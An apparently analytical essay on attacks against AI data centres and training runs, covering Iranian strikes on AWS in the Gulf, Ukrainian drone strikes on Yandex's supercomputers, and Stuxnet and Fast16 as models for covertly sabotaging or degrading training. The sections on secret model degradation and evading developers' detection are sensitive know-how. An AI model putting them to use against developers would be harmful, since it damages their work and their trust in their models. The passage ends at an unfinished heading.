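Keeping copies in several zones is the usual precaution against fires and power cuts, and it protected customers in the Emirates from the first strike. It eventually failed in Bahrain because the damage reached more zones than AWS had designed its services to lose. The database company MongoDB told its customers in a notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that it had no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain.

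*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers in both regions had relocated before the data loss became permanent. Amazon had said earlier that many customers in Bahrain were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Both accounts rely on Amazon's own descriptions, and the company has not published figures for how many customers moved, how long they were down, or how much they lost.

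Customers in Bahrain also had time to move out of the AWS region there. AWS began urging them to leave after the first zone failed at the start of March. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from a networking company, dates the first trouble in a second Bahrain zone to 23 March, and AWS dates the loss of the region to April. Customers without a copy of their data abroad therefore had at least three weeks to make one. They would have had no time to do so if an attack had disabled every zone on the same day.

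Moving also requires free capacity at the destination. Within hours of the first strike, so many customers were starting replacement servers in the undamaged Emirates zones that AWS warned of longer waits and advised them to accept a different type of server if necessary. There was more capacity worldwide, and Sentivel lists more than 20 other AWS regions as working normally.

The strikes did little visible harm to Amazon's overall business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, though Bahrain was offline for most of that time. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion during the year, mostly in new infrastructure, and had announced a $6 billion data centre campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September notices. An attacker trying to reduce Amazon's total computing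 capacity would have had to destroy sites faster than the company was building them, and most of those sites were far from the Gulf.

### Iran's threats and its return to Bahrain

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The semi-official Fars News Agency added that Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Judging by these public statements, Iran was not trying to stop AI training. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including, according to Kahn, Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted that work. If they did, they interrupted the use of a finished model, which is easy to move.

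*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article published by Egypt Independent, reports that early in the war the Revolutionary Guard listed 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir as well as Amazon. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, one of them Iranian.

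On 21 July Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again, with a missile, and gave the same military justification. (The CNN article dates the first attack there to 30 April, but AWS's log records damage from the start of March; 30 April is when AWS announced that repairs would take months.) The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the July attack can't have interrupted much. It could still delay the repairs, and it gave AWS a reason not to install new equipment during the war.

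The repeated strikes on Bahrain are the closest the Gulf case comes to denial. Iran could hit the same site again because the site couldn't move and was still within reach of drones and missiles. But the strikes denied Amazon the use of only one location, and its customers had already left, so each further strike affected them less than the first.

Threats may also affect where companies build. The CNN article describes insurers raising their prices for data centres or declining some risks, and quotes Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, who thinks foreign companies may hesitate to build in the Gulf if they can't protect their sites. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Emirates were revising their plans for AI data centres by September. An attacker can therefore slow construction at sites it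 never hits. The money may go to safer countries instead, which would hurt the Gulf states but not necessarily the American companies investing there.

### What the case implies for AI training

A few cheap weapons closed large sites for months, while most of the work continued elsewhere. If the developer of the hypothetical 90-day training run from the first section had been using the first Emirates site and had nowhere else to go, it would still have been waiting on 12 November, with a delay already exceeding 256 days. With a second cluster of equal size, the same strike would have delayed the run by 15 days.

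The second outcome requires a usable checkpoint. In Bahrain, a developer would have lost a copy stored in another building of the same region unless it moved the copy in time, but a copy in another country would have survived. Weights are easy to copy, so a developer has little excuse for keeping them all in one region.

It is much less certain that a large training run could have resumed elsewhere. A bank's website can run on a handful of rented servers in almost any region, but training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of free, closely linked chips. Servers in the Emirates ran short on the first day under far smaller demands. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is, especially for AI. There is no public evidence that any of the damaged sites, which were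 general cloud sites, was training a frontier model. The services AWS listed as disrupted include SageMaker, which customers use to build and train their own models, and Bedrock, which gives them access to finished ones, alongside more than a hundred others for uses such as databases, email and storage.

The eight-month repair time could also be too high or too low an estimate for a frontier AI cluster. AWS had little reason to hurry, because it could serve its customers from other regions and would have been rebuilding within reach of Iranian missiles. A government that believed it was racing for superintelligence would spend more and accept more danger to restore a site. But a frontier cluster has more of the scarcest chips in one place and more elaborate cooling, so it might take longer to replace than ordinary servers.

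Not every target could be attacked as cheaply, either. Bahrain and the Emirates lie just across the Gulf from Iran, but the largest AI sites are deep inside the United States. An enemy would need very different weapons to reach them and would have to accept a war with the United States. Cheap drones are a more immediate danger to data centres close to a hostile neighbour, as Yandex found in Russia that October.

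## Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex data centres, 2026

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck the data centres where Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, kept all three of its supercomputers. Yandex uses the supercomputers to train YandexGPT, one of Russia's two leading language models, so the strikes are the most direct test so far of whether drones can stop AI training. Nearly two months later, outsiders still can't tell whether the drones damaged the machines or whether Yandex has them running again.

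### Four sites in seven days

Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four nights, then a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI.

| Date | Site | AI supercomputers there | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Whole site shut down |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | None of Yandex's three | Several modules knocked out |
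| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Galushkin | Whole site shut down |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | One due to start work in 2027 | Sberbank reported normal service |

Yandex had six data centres according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), so by that count Ukraine had hit half of them. A caption in KSL's Reuters story, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, puts the number of large ones at only five.

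Kyiv called the Yandex strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Those attacks were continuing in late September, when Russia was calling them a "mandatory digital detox". *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. It also cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, mostly in the Middle East and the Russia-Ukraine war.

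It is unclear how much Ukraine cared about AI. According to Reuters, the campaign appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, and the choice of Sasovo, Vladimir and Balakovo fits that. But Kaluga held none of the supercomputers, and Kyiv's stated reason was retaliation. President Zelensky also welcomed a drop in hostile bots on social media, though others soon disputed the drop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Interrupting AI training may have been one aim among several, or a side effect of an attack on Russia's largest internet company.

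The Sberbank strike is harder to assess. Reuters described the site as Russia's biggest data centre, while the Council on Foreign Relations article said it was still under construction. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working. If the site was unfinished, that may be because customers didn't yet depend on it much, though a Russian military blogger took it as proof that Sberbank had protected its site better than Yandex had. The site's supercomputer was not due to start until 2027, so the strike could delay it but not interrupt any training on it.

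### What stopped and what came back

The first effects were mostly on services unrelated to AI. Russians could not order taxis, make payments or check their email, and some had money frozen in Yandex's payment service. Banks, shops and news sites that rented space from Yandex also went down. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers by mid-2026.

Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, citing the BBC's Russian service, reports that Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five. But Yandex lost two sites and part of a third, its largest. In a simplified example where the six sites are equal and any five have just enough capacity to do all the work, four sites can handle 80 per cent of the normal load and three can handle 60 per cent. On these assumptions, Yandex lacked capacity for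 between a fifth and two-fifths of its usual work.

Yandex's cloud platform went into emergency mode after the third strike. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to rent servers from its competitors and arranged with three of them to speed up the transfers.

Everyday services began to return within days. By 10 November engineers had restored access to 97.16 per cent of cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The remaining 2.84 per cent could not be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. On 2 December Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that 99.99 per cent of files on Yandex's storage service,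 Disk, were accessible.

Replacing equipment is slower. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source's estimate that deliveries could take up to six months. Market participants thought it nearly impossible to buy servers in large numbers before the end of the year. Yandex gave no date for restoring the damaged sites. The high recovery figures for data are therefore a poor measure of how much computing capacity the company has regained.

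### Two accounts of the supercomputers

Yandex did not comment on its supercomputers for more than two weeks. During that time, the independent science outlet T-invariant interviewed four computing specialists, who were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. Meduza published the article in English as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). On 26 October Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were intact.

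| | T-invariant's article, 15 October | Yandex, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the machines | Probably serious damage from fire and smoke | No damage |
| Time to recover | Months to clean, years to replace Nvidia chips | Already moved, with work to resume soon |
| Basis | The fires and the way the sites are cooled | The company's own access to the machines |
| Main weakness | Describes what smoke could have done | No published independent inspection |

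The specialists argue that smoke could reach machines the flames never touched, because Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air. Soot conducts electricity, so it can connect the closely spaced metal tracks on a circuit board and cause short circuits. Smoke can also corrode the metal over time, so a machine that survives the fire may fail later.

Some of this is well supported. Video from Sasovo showed smoke pouring from the site, and Yandex has publicly described its outside-air cooling. Yandex admitted in November that some equipment was too badly damaged for data recovery, so the strikes did destroy hardware. But none of this shows that soot reached the supercomputers. Whether it did would depend on where the fire was, how well the filters worked and how quickly the fans stopped. Yandex had also begun adding liquid cooling to some racks in the summer. The specialists thought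 this would protect equipment better in a fire, but doubted that Yandex had finished the work everywhere.

Yandex was in a much better position to know, but it also had good reasons to reassure customers and investors. Its disclosures since the strikes make it somewhat more credible. It acknowledged that two sites had closed and that modules at Kaluga had failed, and it later admitted losing customers' data. However, customers could see the data losses for themselves, whereas very few people outside the company could check the state of its supercomputers.

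The move, if it happened as described, is the best evidence for Yandex's account. The announcement came 18 days after the attack on Sasovo and 15 days after the one on Vladimir. Yandex probably could not have completed months of cleaning in that time, and it would have had little reason to set up ruined machines at a new site. Even so, the company might call a machine undamaged after replacing a few parts, or might not yet have found faults that appear only under heavy use.

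The two accounts are also partly compatible, because the specialists were talking about Yandex's computing capacity as a whole as well as its three best-known machines. A fire could have destroyed ordinary servers in one hall and left a supercomputer in another untouched. The specialists would then have been right about serious damage but wrong about the supercomputers.

### Whether training has resumed

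An undamaged machine still can't train anything until it has power, cooling and network connections. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes a Yandex statement that the supercomputers were "now being deployed at new computing sites". The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the statement as saying they would rejoin Yandex's services "once brought back online". Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that they would start work soon. So even by Yandex's account, none of the three was running on 26 October.

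By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the machines were training models again. The recovery figures from November and December cover stored files, which Yandex could restore without its supercomputers. A new version of YandexGPT would not confirm this either, because Yandex could train it on other chips. A new performance test of the three machines would be better evidence.

Suppose the invented 90-day training run from the first section had been running on one of the Sasovo machines, with 30 days left and a safe checkpoint from the day before the strike. If the machine was undamaged, the wait was at least 18 days and the delay at least 19, including the day of lost work. The delay would be about 121 days if the machine needed four months of cleaning, and about 731 if Yandex had to wait two years for new chips. New chips twice as fast would save only about 15 of those 731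 days, because nearly all the delay comes from waiting for them.

These delays apply to one hypothetical run. It is not publicly known whether Yandex was training a large model on 8 October, or where it kept its checkpoints. The strikes also did not hit the two existing supercomputers of Sberbank, Russia's other leading developer, so it could continue training its GigaChat model.

The uncertainty is a problem for the attacker too. Public evidence doesn't show whether Ukraine set Yandex back by a few weeks or by years, though Ukraine's intelligence services may know more. A government that relied on strikes to keep a rival below some level of AI capability would have to decide whether to attack again. In this case, satellite pictures of burnt roofs would not be enough to decide, because the machines may have been removed from the buildings in working order.

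### Why Russia was so exposed

Russia has few large machines for training AI. Yandex had two of them at Sasovo: Chervonenkis, Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer, and Lyapunov, the third most powerful. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the company's three supercomputers work independently and don't have to be in the same place. Work from a damaged machine could therefore move to another, but Ukraine struck the third machine's site only three days after Sasovo. The attacks on the two sites put all three machines out of service for at least two weeks.

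They are also small by the standards of leading developers. The Insider gives their combined speed as 50.36 petaflops, or about 50,000 trillion calculations a second. Nvidia rates the A100, the chip they use, at up to 19.5 trillion calculations a second for the kind of arithmetic that supercomputer rankings measure. That implies at least 2,600 chips, and probably a few thousand, since real machines don't reach their rated speed. Colossus 2, by comparison, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, which are newer and faster than A100s.

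Replacing even a few thousand chips would be difficult for Russia. Western sanctions restrict sales of advanced chips to the country, and the A100 dates from 2020. Nine days before the first strike, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said the difficulty of buying modern AI chips was the biggest reason Russia lags behind the United States and China. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) had described the same problem.

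Sanctions slow the replacement of equipment but don't stop it. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT expert, told Reuters that equipment still reaches the country by indirect routes and at high cost. A buyer first has to find a seller who isn't afraid of the sanctions. Sberbank is also negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but its deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, considers Nvidia's dominance in the software used to program AI chips a bigger problem than the supply of chips. A developer that replaced Nvidia chips with Chinese ones might have to adapt its programs before continuing a training run, which would add to the delay.

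The lack of spare capacity makes each loss worse. Yandex uses its supercomputers both to run its services and to train models. When capacity is short, services and training compete for any chips that can do both jobs, and the company is under public pressure to restore payments and taxis first. Its advice to customers to move to competitors suggests that it had little computing power to spare for a displaced training run. It also had no obvious second cluster, because both sites with supercomputers had closed.

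The attack was also easier because the sites were within range of Ukrainian drones and because Ukraine, already at war with Russia for more than four years, did not have to weigh the risk of starting a war.

Even a long halt to training would not have deprived Russia of AI. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled only 54 per cent of the text processed on its platform for business customers in the first half of the year. The Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek together handled nearly 35 per cent, and an American model that anyone can download handled another 7.5 per cent. Russian companies can run such models on any suitable servers they have left.

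Later strikes might also achieve less. Russian data centre operators have started buying anti-drone equipment, and the government has discussed protection with the military. An August decree lets the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities. Yandex's supercomputers are at new sites, which the company did not name in its announcement, so Ukraine would have to find them before striking them again. Yandex also now has a strong reason to keep them apart.

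### How much carries over to the United States and China

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin expects the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is so far behind. Estimates of the gap vary widely. Sberbank puts it at up to nine months, but it sells one of the models in question and so has an interest in making the gap look small. A Kremlin-aligned university puts it at three to five years. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) also places Russia far behind.

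Martin also argues that data centres everywhere share the features that made these vulnerable, namely their size, fixed location and interdependent systems. The damage at Sasovo and Vladimir supports him, since a few drones closed entire sites, as they had in the Gulf. But he wrote ten days before Yandex announced that it had moved its supercomputers. If the announcement is accurate, the most valuable machines in these buildings were not fixed targets.

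Leading American developers rely on much larger sites to stay ahead, so they would find it much harder to rescue their chips in this way, even if every chip survived. A few thousand A100s need only a few megawatts, and many ordinary data centres could make room for them, but Colossus 2 needs hundreds of times as much power. Moving all its chips would be a huge job, and there might be nowhere else with enough free power and cooling to run them together.

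American developers have other advantages that matter more after a strike. They can buy the newest chips legally and have far more total capacity, and several companies are training leading models at once. An attacker who closed two American sites would leave many others working. Disabling the country's largest sites would still hurt, because small sites can't easily take over the biggest training runs, but it would do far less harm than two strikes did to Yandex. An attacker would also have to risk starting a war, whereas Ukraine was already at war with Russia.

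China falls somewhere between the two. American export controls limit its access to the best Nvidia chips, so a Chinese developer that lost a cluster of them might struggle to find exact replacements, as Yandex would. But China also makes its own AI chips, which its companies don't have to smuggle in. It has more developers and sites than Russia, so the government has more capacity to redirect if it decides one project has to continue. A campaign to halt Chinese training would have to remove much of that capacity and keep it from being rebuilt, which is much harder than Ukraine's task.

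## Stuxnet and what cyberattacks could do to a training run

The strikes in the Gulf and in Russia happened during wars. In peacetime, a state that wanted to slow a rival's AI would probably begin at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder, with covert software sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres as a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They class deciding when to use such attacks as a harder, "wicked" problem. Stuxnet, the best-known attempt by states to hold back another country's technology with software, suggests that even the preparation is hard. The United States and Israel began infecting Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with this malware in 2007, and analysts still disagree about whether it slowed Iran's nuclear programme at all.

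### What happened at Natanz

A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, broke often even without sabotage. Stuxnet took over equipment that controlled the centrifuges and made them run in ways that damaged them, while the control room displayed normal readings recorded earlier. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that the plant's managers blamed the breakages on human error.

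The control computers had no internet connection, so someone had to bring Stuxnet in. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), by the journalist Kim Zetter, a Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007. It stayed hidden for three years, until copies spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. The security company Symantec analysed the code and found that an early version was in use between 2007 and 2009, before the versions that were discovered first.

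Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international nuclear inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and had 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to a tenth of these IR-1 centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, which would be about 870. If Stuxnet was responsible, it broke somewhat more centrifuges in a few months than would normally fail in a year. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a similar count of 980 but describes it as a fifth of the plant's centrifuges. That implies a total of only about 4,900, perhaps because it excludes machines that were installed but not in use.

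Stuxnet may not have caused all the breakages. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* mentions manufacturing faults, a shortage of good parts and trouble with the plant's own control system as other possible causes. Albright and colleagues considered bad manufacturing and found it less convincing, because most of the trouble was in the second section Iran built, and it would be unusual for those centrifuges to be worse than the ones in the first. Bad manufacturing also wouldn't explain why the centrifuges took so long to fail.

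Meanwhile, Iran produced more enriched uranium. By the Cato Institute's figures, monthly output rose from 80 to 120 kilograms during the attack in 2009 and 2010, and the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Albright and colleagues also saw a marked rise in output after November 2009, though output stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

### The disputed delay

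The two best-known sceptical studies of Stuxnet date from 2013. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyberattacks are harder to carry out and easier to defend against than most people assumed. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* concluded that the evidence of Stuxnet's impact was circumstantial and inconclusive. Both estimated a far smaller setback than early accounts did.

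| Source of the estimate | Setback to Iran |
|---|---|
| Early estimates, according to the Cato Institute | Three to five years |
| Later assessments, according to the Cato Institute | A matter of months |
| Albright and colleagues, February 2011 | Slower expansion of the plant in 2010, but no delay in accumulating enriched uranium |
| Lindsay | At best, a temporary slowdown in enrichment |
| Barzashka | Unproven, and possibly a net benefit to Iran |

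The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things, such as centrifuges lost or uranium enriched. The newspaper Dawn quotes the February 2011 update by Albright and colleagues, which calls the attack's effect significant because it used up scarce replacement centrifuges and delayed the plant's growth. The same update says that the attack did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

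A rough calculation shows why the early estimates look too high. Suppose that all 8,692 centrifuges would otherwise have been producing equally, and that Iran needed six months to replace 1,000 of them. Iran would have lost 11.5 per cent of six months' output, or about three weeks' worth. A three-year delay would have required much larger indirect effects, and the production figures show little sign of them.

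Rising output doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, since Iran might have produced even more without it. Barzashka goes further than most in suggesting that Stuxnet helped Iran. One possible reason, given in the Cato Institute article, is that the attack spurred Iran to increase production. But the figures would look much the same if Iran had already been planning the increase.

The attackers may not have wanted a long delay. Zetter writes that they aimed for gradual damage that engineers couldn't trace, to buy time to bring Iran back to negotiations. A delay of a few months could help with that. The Cato Institute doubts that Stuxnet achieved even this, because Iran had offered concessions in 2003, when it had only 164 centrifuges running, and did not agree to freeze parts of its programme until November 2013, when its stockpile was far larger. Iran also retaliated with cyberattacks on American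 banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Israel and the United States still bombed Natanz in 2025.

### Crashing a training run

A cyberattack that only crashed an AI training run would do less than Stuxnet did, because it would leave the equipment intact. Developers are also used to crashes. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, during which the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful work. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to make a significant intervention only three times.

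Runs have grown larger since then, but recovery has become faster because designs like Meta's newer one restart only the affected group of chips.

The share of time a training run loses to crashes is roughly the recovery time divided by the time between crashes. If restarts take ten minutes, an attacker would have to crash the whole cluster every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day, to halve the speed of an otherwise trouble-free run.

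Engineers would notice that on the first day. They would probably disconnect the cluster, reinstall its software from clean copies and resume from a checkpoint. If this took a week, the hypothetical 90-day run from the first section would finish eight days late, because it would also have to repeat one day of work.

Stuxnet became famous because it broke machines, and an attack that did the same to a data centre would be much more serious. Such damage is conceivable because power and cooling depend on computer-controlled equipment. Replacing that equipment could take months, or more than two years for a large transformer. However, industrial sites often have safety systems that work independently of the main controls, and Albright and colleagues thought such systems might have saved some of the centrifuges at Natanz. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), Lindsay called Stuxnet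 the only cyberattack then known to have damaged physical infrastructure, which suggests either that such attacks are difficult or that states had seen little use for them.

### Making a model worse in secret

An attacker might do better to let the run finish but corrupt the result. Fast16, a less famous piece of malware from 2005, is a closer precedent for this than Stuxnet. SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) described how it altered the results of scientific calculations. Symantec then established that it interfered with simulations of nuclear explosions. The physicist David Albright, whose institute also estimated the damage at Natanz, believes the target was Iran.

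Fast16 made successful simulated tests look like failures. Albright told Zetter that engineers would probably not have noticed anything odd if Fast16 lowered the true values by only 1 to 5 per cent. They might have kept changing a sound design. Trying another computer would not have helped, because Fast16 spread across the local network and produced the same false results everywhere. Albright thinks the delays could have been significant, but there is no public measurement of the time the engineers lost.

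SentinelLABS calls Fast16 a harbinger of sabotage against very expensive computing work of national importance. Dark Reading's *20-Year-Old Malware Rewrites History of Cyber Sabotage* reports that researchers think AI training is vulnerable to the same kind of tampering, although Fast16 itself can't run on modern machines. Training is a less obvious target than a weapons simulation because it tolerates small random errors well. An attacker would have to cause errors that were large enough to matter or that consistently pushed the model in a bad direction.

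Developers would have a good chance of noticing large or sudden changes. They watch the model's error throughout the run and return to an earlier checkpoint when it jumps, as the K2-Horizon team did. They also train small models first to forecast how well the large one should do, then test the finished model on thousands of questions. Some already look for chips that return wrong numbers without reporting a fault. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's unplanned interruptions to such silent errors.

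They would be more likely to miss a model that was slightly worse than it should have been. Nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model ought to be, whereas a centrifuge has a rated output. If the same tampering affected the small experiments, the forecast would be too low as well, and the large model would appear to be on track. Tests could also miss a weakness in a subject they didn't cover. Everyday faults would help hide the tampering, as the IR-1's poor reliability did at Natanz.

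A developer could also detect sabotage by comparing its models with those of rivals. If its models kept falling behind others trained with similar resources, it would look for the reason. But it might blame its own methods first, as the managers at Natanz blamed their staff.

The need to stay hidden also limits the harm a cyberattack can do. Lindsay makes this point about Stuxnet, which reduced the plant's efficiency without causing a catastrophic breakdown, probably because its makers feared discovery. Aanonsen describes a broader version of the argument by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. The scholar Jason Healey replies that the effects of repeated operations can add up, and that states may have achieved little so far because they were unwilling to take bigger risks.

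In AI, a small hidden loss would not accumulate the way Healey suggests, at least under simple assumptions. Suppose a developer's computing capacity doubles every seven months, as the record for the largest AI site does, and sabotage secretly wastes a fixed share of it.

| Share of compute wasted | How far the developer falls behind |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | About 1 month |
| 25 per cent | About 3 months |
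| 50 per cent | 7 months |

The delay does not grow as the sabotage continues. After three years of losing 10 per cent of its compute, the developer would still be only about a month behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay could grow if the developer used each model to help build the next, because a weaker model would then slow its successor too. Wasting half the compute would cause a much longer delay, but would be very hard to hide from people who check their results against forecasts.

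The attacker might cause more delay if the developer discovers the tampering. Suppose someone began tampering with the hypothetical run at the end of day 10 and the developer discovered it on day 90, just as training finished. If the developer spent two weeks cleaning its systems and then resumed from its day 10 checkpoint, it would have to repeat 80 days of work and would finish 94 days late. The attacker could hardly plan for this, because it depends on the developer discovering the tampering late. Discovery on day 15 would delay the run by only 19 days.

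### Making developers doubt their own model

Stuxnet continued to harm Iran's programme after its discovery. Zetter writes that it undermined the engineers' confidence in their computers and equipment. An AI developer that found an intruder in its cluster would have similar doubts about its training data, its code and every checkpoint saved since the intruder arrived.

The safest response is to return to the last checkpoint that the developer trusts and repeat all the training since. In the invented run, if the developer discovered the intrusion at the end of day 60 and trusted no checkpoint, it would have to start again. If it spent two months on checks before restarting, it would finish 120 days late. It might lose much less time if it could establish when the intruder arrived. Keeping old checkpoints where the intruder couldn't alter them would therefore be worth far more than the storage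 costs.

A developer can reduce its doubts by repeating part of the run on separate machines and comparing the results. But large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so two untampered runs can differ slightly, and that difference might hide very small tampering.

How long the doubts last also depends on what the model is for. A company that sells a chatbot might release it after a few extra tests. A government that wanted the model to control weapons, or to design its own successor, might demand assurance that nobody could give. Yet the same government might accept the risk if it thought a rival was about to overtake it, and the attacker has little influence over that choice.

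A false rumour of sabotage could have some of the same effect, and would take few resources. But Lindsay, in his exchange with Kello, identifies a more basic problem with using cyberattacks as a threat. Most cyberweapons depend on secrecy, so a state can't show its rival what it could do without helping the rival to prevent it. MAIM needs threats that the other side believes, and it is hard for a state to make a threat believable while keeping its access to a training cluster hidden.

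### Whether the same attacker can succeed again

The Cato Institute describes cyberweapons as effectively single-use, because a victim can usually find and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Lindsay's account of Stuxnet supports this, noting that after its discovery Iran received free expertise and software patches from security specialists around the world. Iran could also make many easy improvements, since Natanz had relied on default passwords and left publicly known flaws unpatched.

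But attackers can keep using a cyberweapon until someone discovers it. Stuxnet went undiscovered for three years, and Fast16 may have gone undiscovered for far longer. Its makers finished the surviving version in August 2005, somebody uploaded a copy to a public malware database in 2017, and a researcher noticed it only in 2019. It is not clear whether its victims ever noticed it. Symantec's *Fast16* reports code tailored to as many as ten versions of the targeted software, which suggests that the attackers updated the malware as the software changed. Losing one way in might not have ended such a long operation.

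Natanz also had a sudden blackout in 2021. The Intercept (2021) reported that Albright suspected sabotage meant to destroy centrifuges. The public evidence doesn't establish that this was a cyberattack, but the incident shows why repairing software may not be enough, since a determined enemy can try another method against the same plant.

Isolation has similar limits. A developer could cut its training cluster off from the internet and restrict who brings equipment and files inside. That would stop many intruders, though Natanz was also cut off from the internet and Stuxnet still got in. A fully isolated cluster also couldn't send checkpoints to outside storage or share reinforcement learning work with other sites. If the developer kept all its backups on site as a result, a missile strike could destroy them along with the cluster. It could avoid this by carrying copies out on disks, though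 that would be slower and less convenient.

AI is shortening the time it takes to figure out what malware does. SentinelOne's researchers had tried for years to work out what Fast16 did, and succeeded in 2026 after they turned to AI. The example is limited, because they already had the file and AI didn't catch it running on a live system. Still, a suspicious program is much less of a threat to a defender who can understand it in days instead of years.

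The same abilities help attackers find flaws, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. It's hard to say in general who gains more. But MAIM was designed for the case where the target is the developer closest to superintelligence, which can use its own best models to inspect its systems. A rival that is behind in AI would probably attack with weaker tools. The developer's advantage would be small if the rival were only a few months behind, and it would do little against a trusted employee who helped the attacker.

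AI sites also change quickly, which favours the developer. Zetter traces preparations for Stuxnet back to at least November 2005, about two years before the mole installed it. At the recent rate of growth, the largest AI site becomes about ten times as powerful over two years, and much of its equipment and software changes. An attacker would have to plan for a target that didn't exist when the work began, or keep revising its tools, as the makers of Fast16 apparently did. AI may shorten the preparation, but the attacker would still need to know the particular site well.

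### How long the effects could last

A cyberattack that only stops a run would probably delay it by days or weeks. To keep the run stopped, the attacker would need a new way in each time the developer cleaned its systems, and the developer would be on guard after the first attack. An attack that destroyed scarce equipment could delay the run by months or years, but the delay would then depend more on a slow supply chain than on the attacker's continued access to the computers.

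Hidden degradation could last much longer. Suppose a developer completes consecutive 90-day runs and has the same independent chance of discovering the sabotage in each.

| Chance of discovery in each run | Chance of staying hidden for a year | Chance of staying hidden for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 66 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 24 per cent | About 1 per cent |

These chances are invented, but they show how hard it would be to match Stuxnet's three years against a developer that tests a new model every few months. If each test had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the sabotage, it would have an even chance of lasting about 20 months. Sabotage that hard to detect would have to be subtle, and might keep the developer only a month or so behind.

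The developer's distrust could outlast the intrusion, perhaps by weeks or months, and any later fault might revive it. But it ends when the developer finds a trusted copy or decides to take the risk. An attacker that needed to be sure of a delay of several years would have to destroy equipment and hope that the rival couldn't replace it quickly.

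## The Colossus data centre in Memphis and the speed of rebuilding

A strike that destroys equipment delays a rival only until it has working equipment again. The best-known example of fast construction is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024 to train its Grok models. Musk announced that xAI had put 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips into service there in 122 days. A large American data centre usually takes about two years to build. If a developer could always build as fast as xAI did, destroying a site would delay it by about four months.

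### What the 122 days covered

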